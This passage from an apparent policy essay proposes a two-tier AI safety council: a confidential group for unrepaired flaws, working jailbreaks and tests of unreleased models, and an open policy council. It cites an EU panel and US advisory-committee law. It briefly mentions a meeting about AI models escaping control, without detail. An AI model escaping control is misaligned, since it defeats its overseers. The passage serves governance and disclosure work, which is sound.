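Wider membership makes leaks more likely. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others, a group of eight would have an 8% chance of at least one leak and a group of 100 would have a 63% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because some members are more careful than others and a large company has thousands of employees who could leak. Even so, a council should not send a working jailbreak to 100 organisations before developers have fixed the flaw it exploits.

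Most of a council's policy work does not involve such secrets. A two-tier design would separate the two kinds of work:

| | Confidential group | Policy council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Frontier developers, cloud providers, government evaluators, a few independent experts | Developers of all sizes, deployers, researchers, civil society |
| Subjects | Unrepaired flaws, attempted theft, tests of unreleased models | Standards, reporting deadlines, emergency plans |
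| Main decision | Whom to warn, and how | What to advise, by segment vote |
| Publication | Number of alerts and time taken to pass them on | Drafts, comments and votes |

Small organisations could still have people in the confidential group. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's personnel vetting, which would help a start-up that has nobody with a clearance. Several small firms could also share one expert, who could not repeat classified details to them but could insist that every alert include a version the firms could use.

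The EU already has a similar arrangement. A scientific panel of independent experts works alongside the forum. Its members mostly work in universities and sign declarations of confidentiality. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control. A small group can meet that quickly, but a forum of 174 probably can't. The panel has no company representatives, though, so it doesn't show whether rival developers would speak frankly in front of independent experts.

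In a US council, the two tiers could also operate under different legal rules. The confidential group would need ANCHOR-CI's exemption from FACA. The policy council could meet under FACA's ordinary rules, which require balanced membership and so would give smaller actors a stronger claim to a seat than relying on the CISA director's approval does.

The main danger is that the confidential group would control what everyone else knows. Its members could delay a warning that embarrassed one of them, or agree on a standard in private and present it to the policy council as finished. The charter could forbid the group from drafting policy, set a deadline for turning each alert into a bulletin, and let an independent reviewer with a clearance see what the group had withheld. The policy council would also need the right to question the group and get written answers, because a hospital may notice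 a pattern of failures before any developer does.
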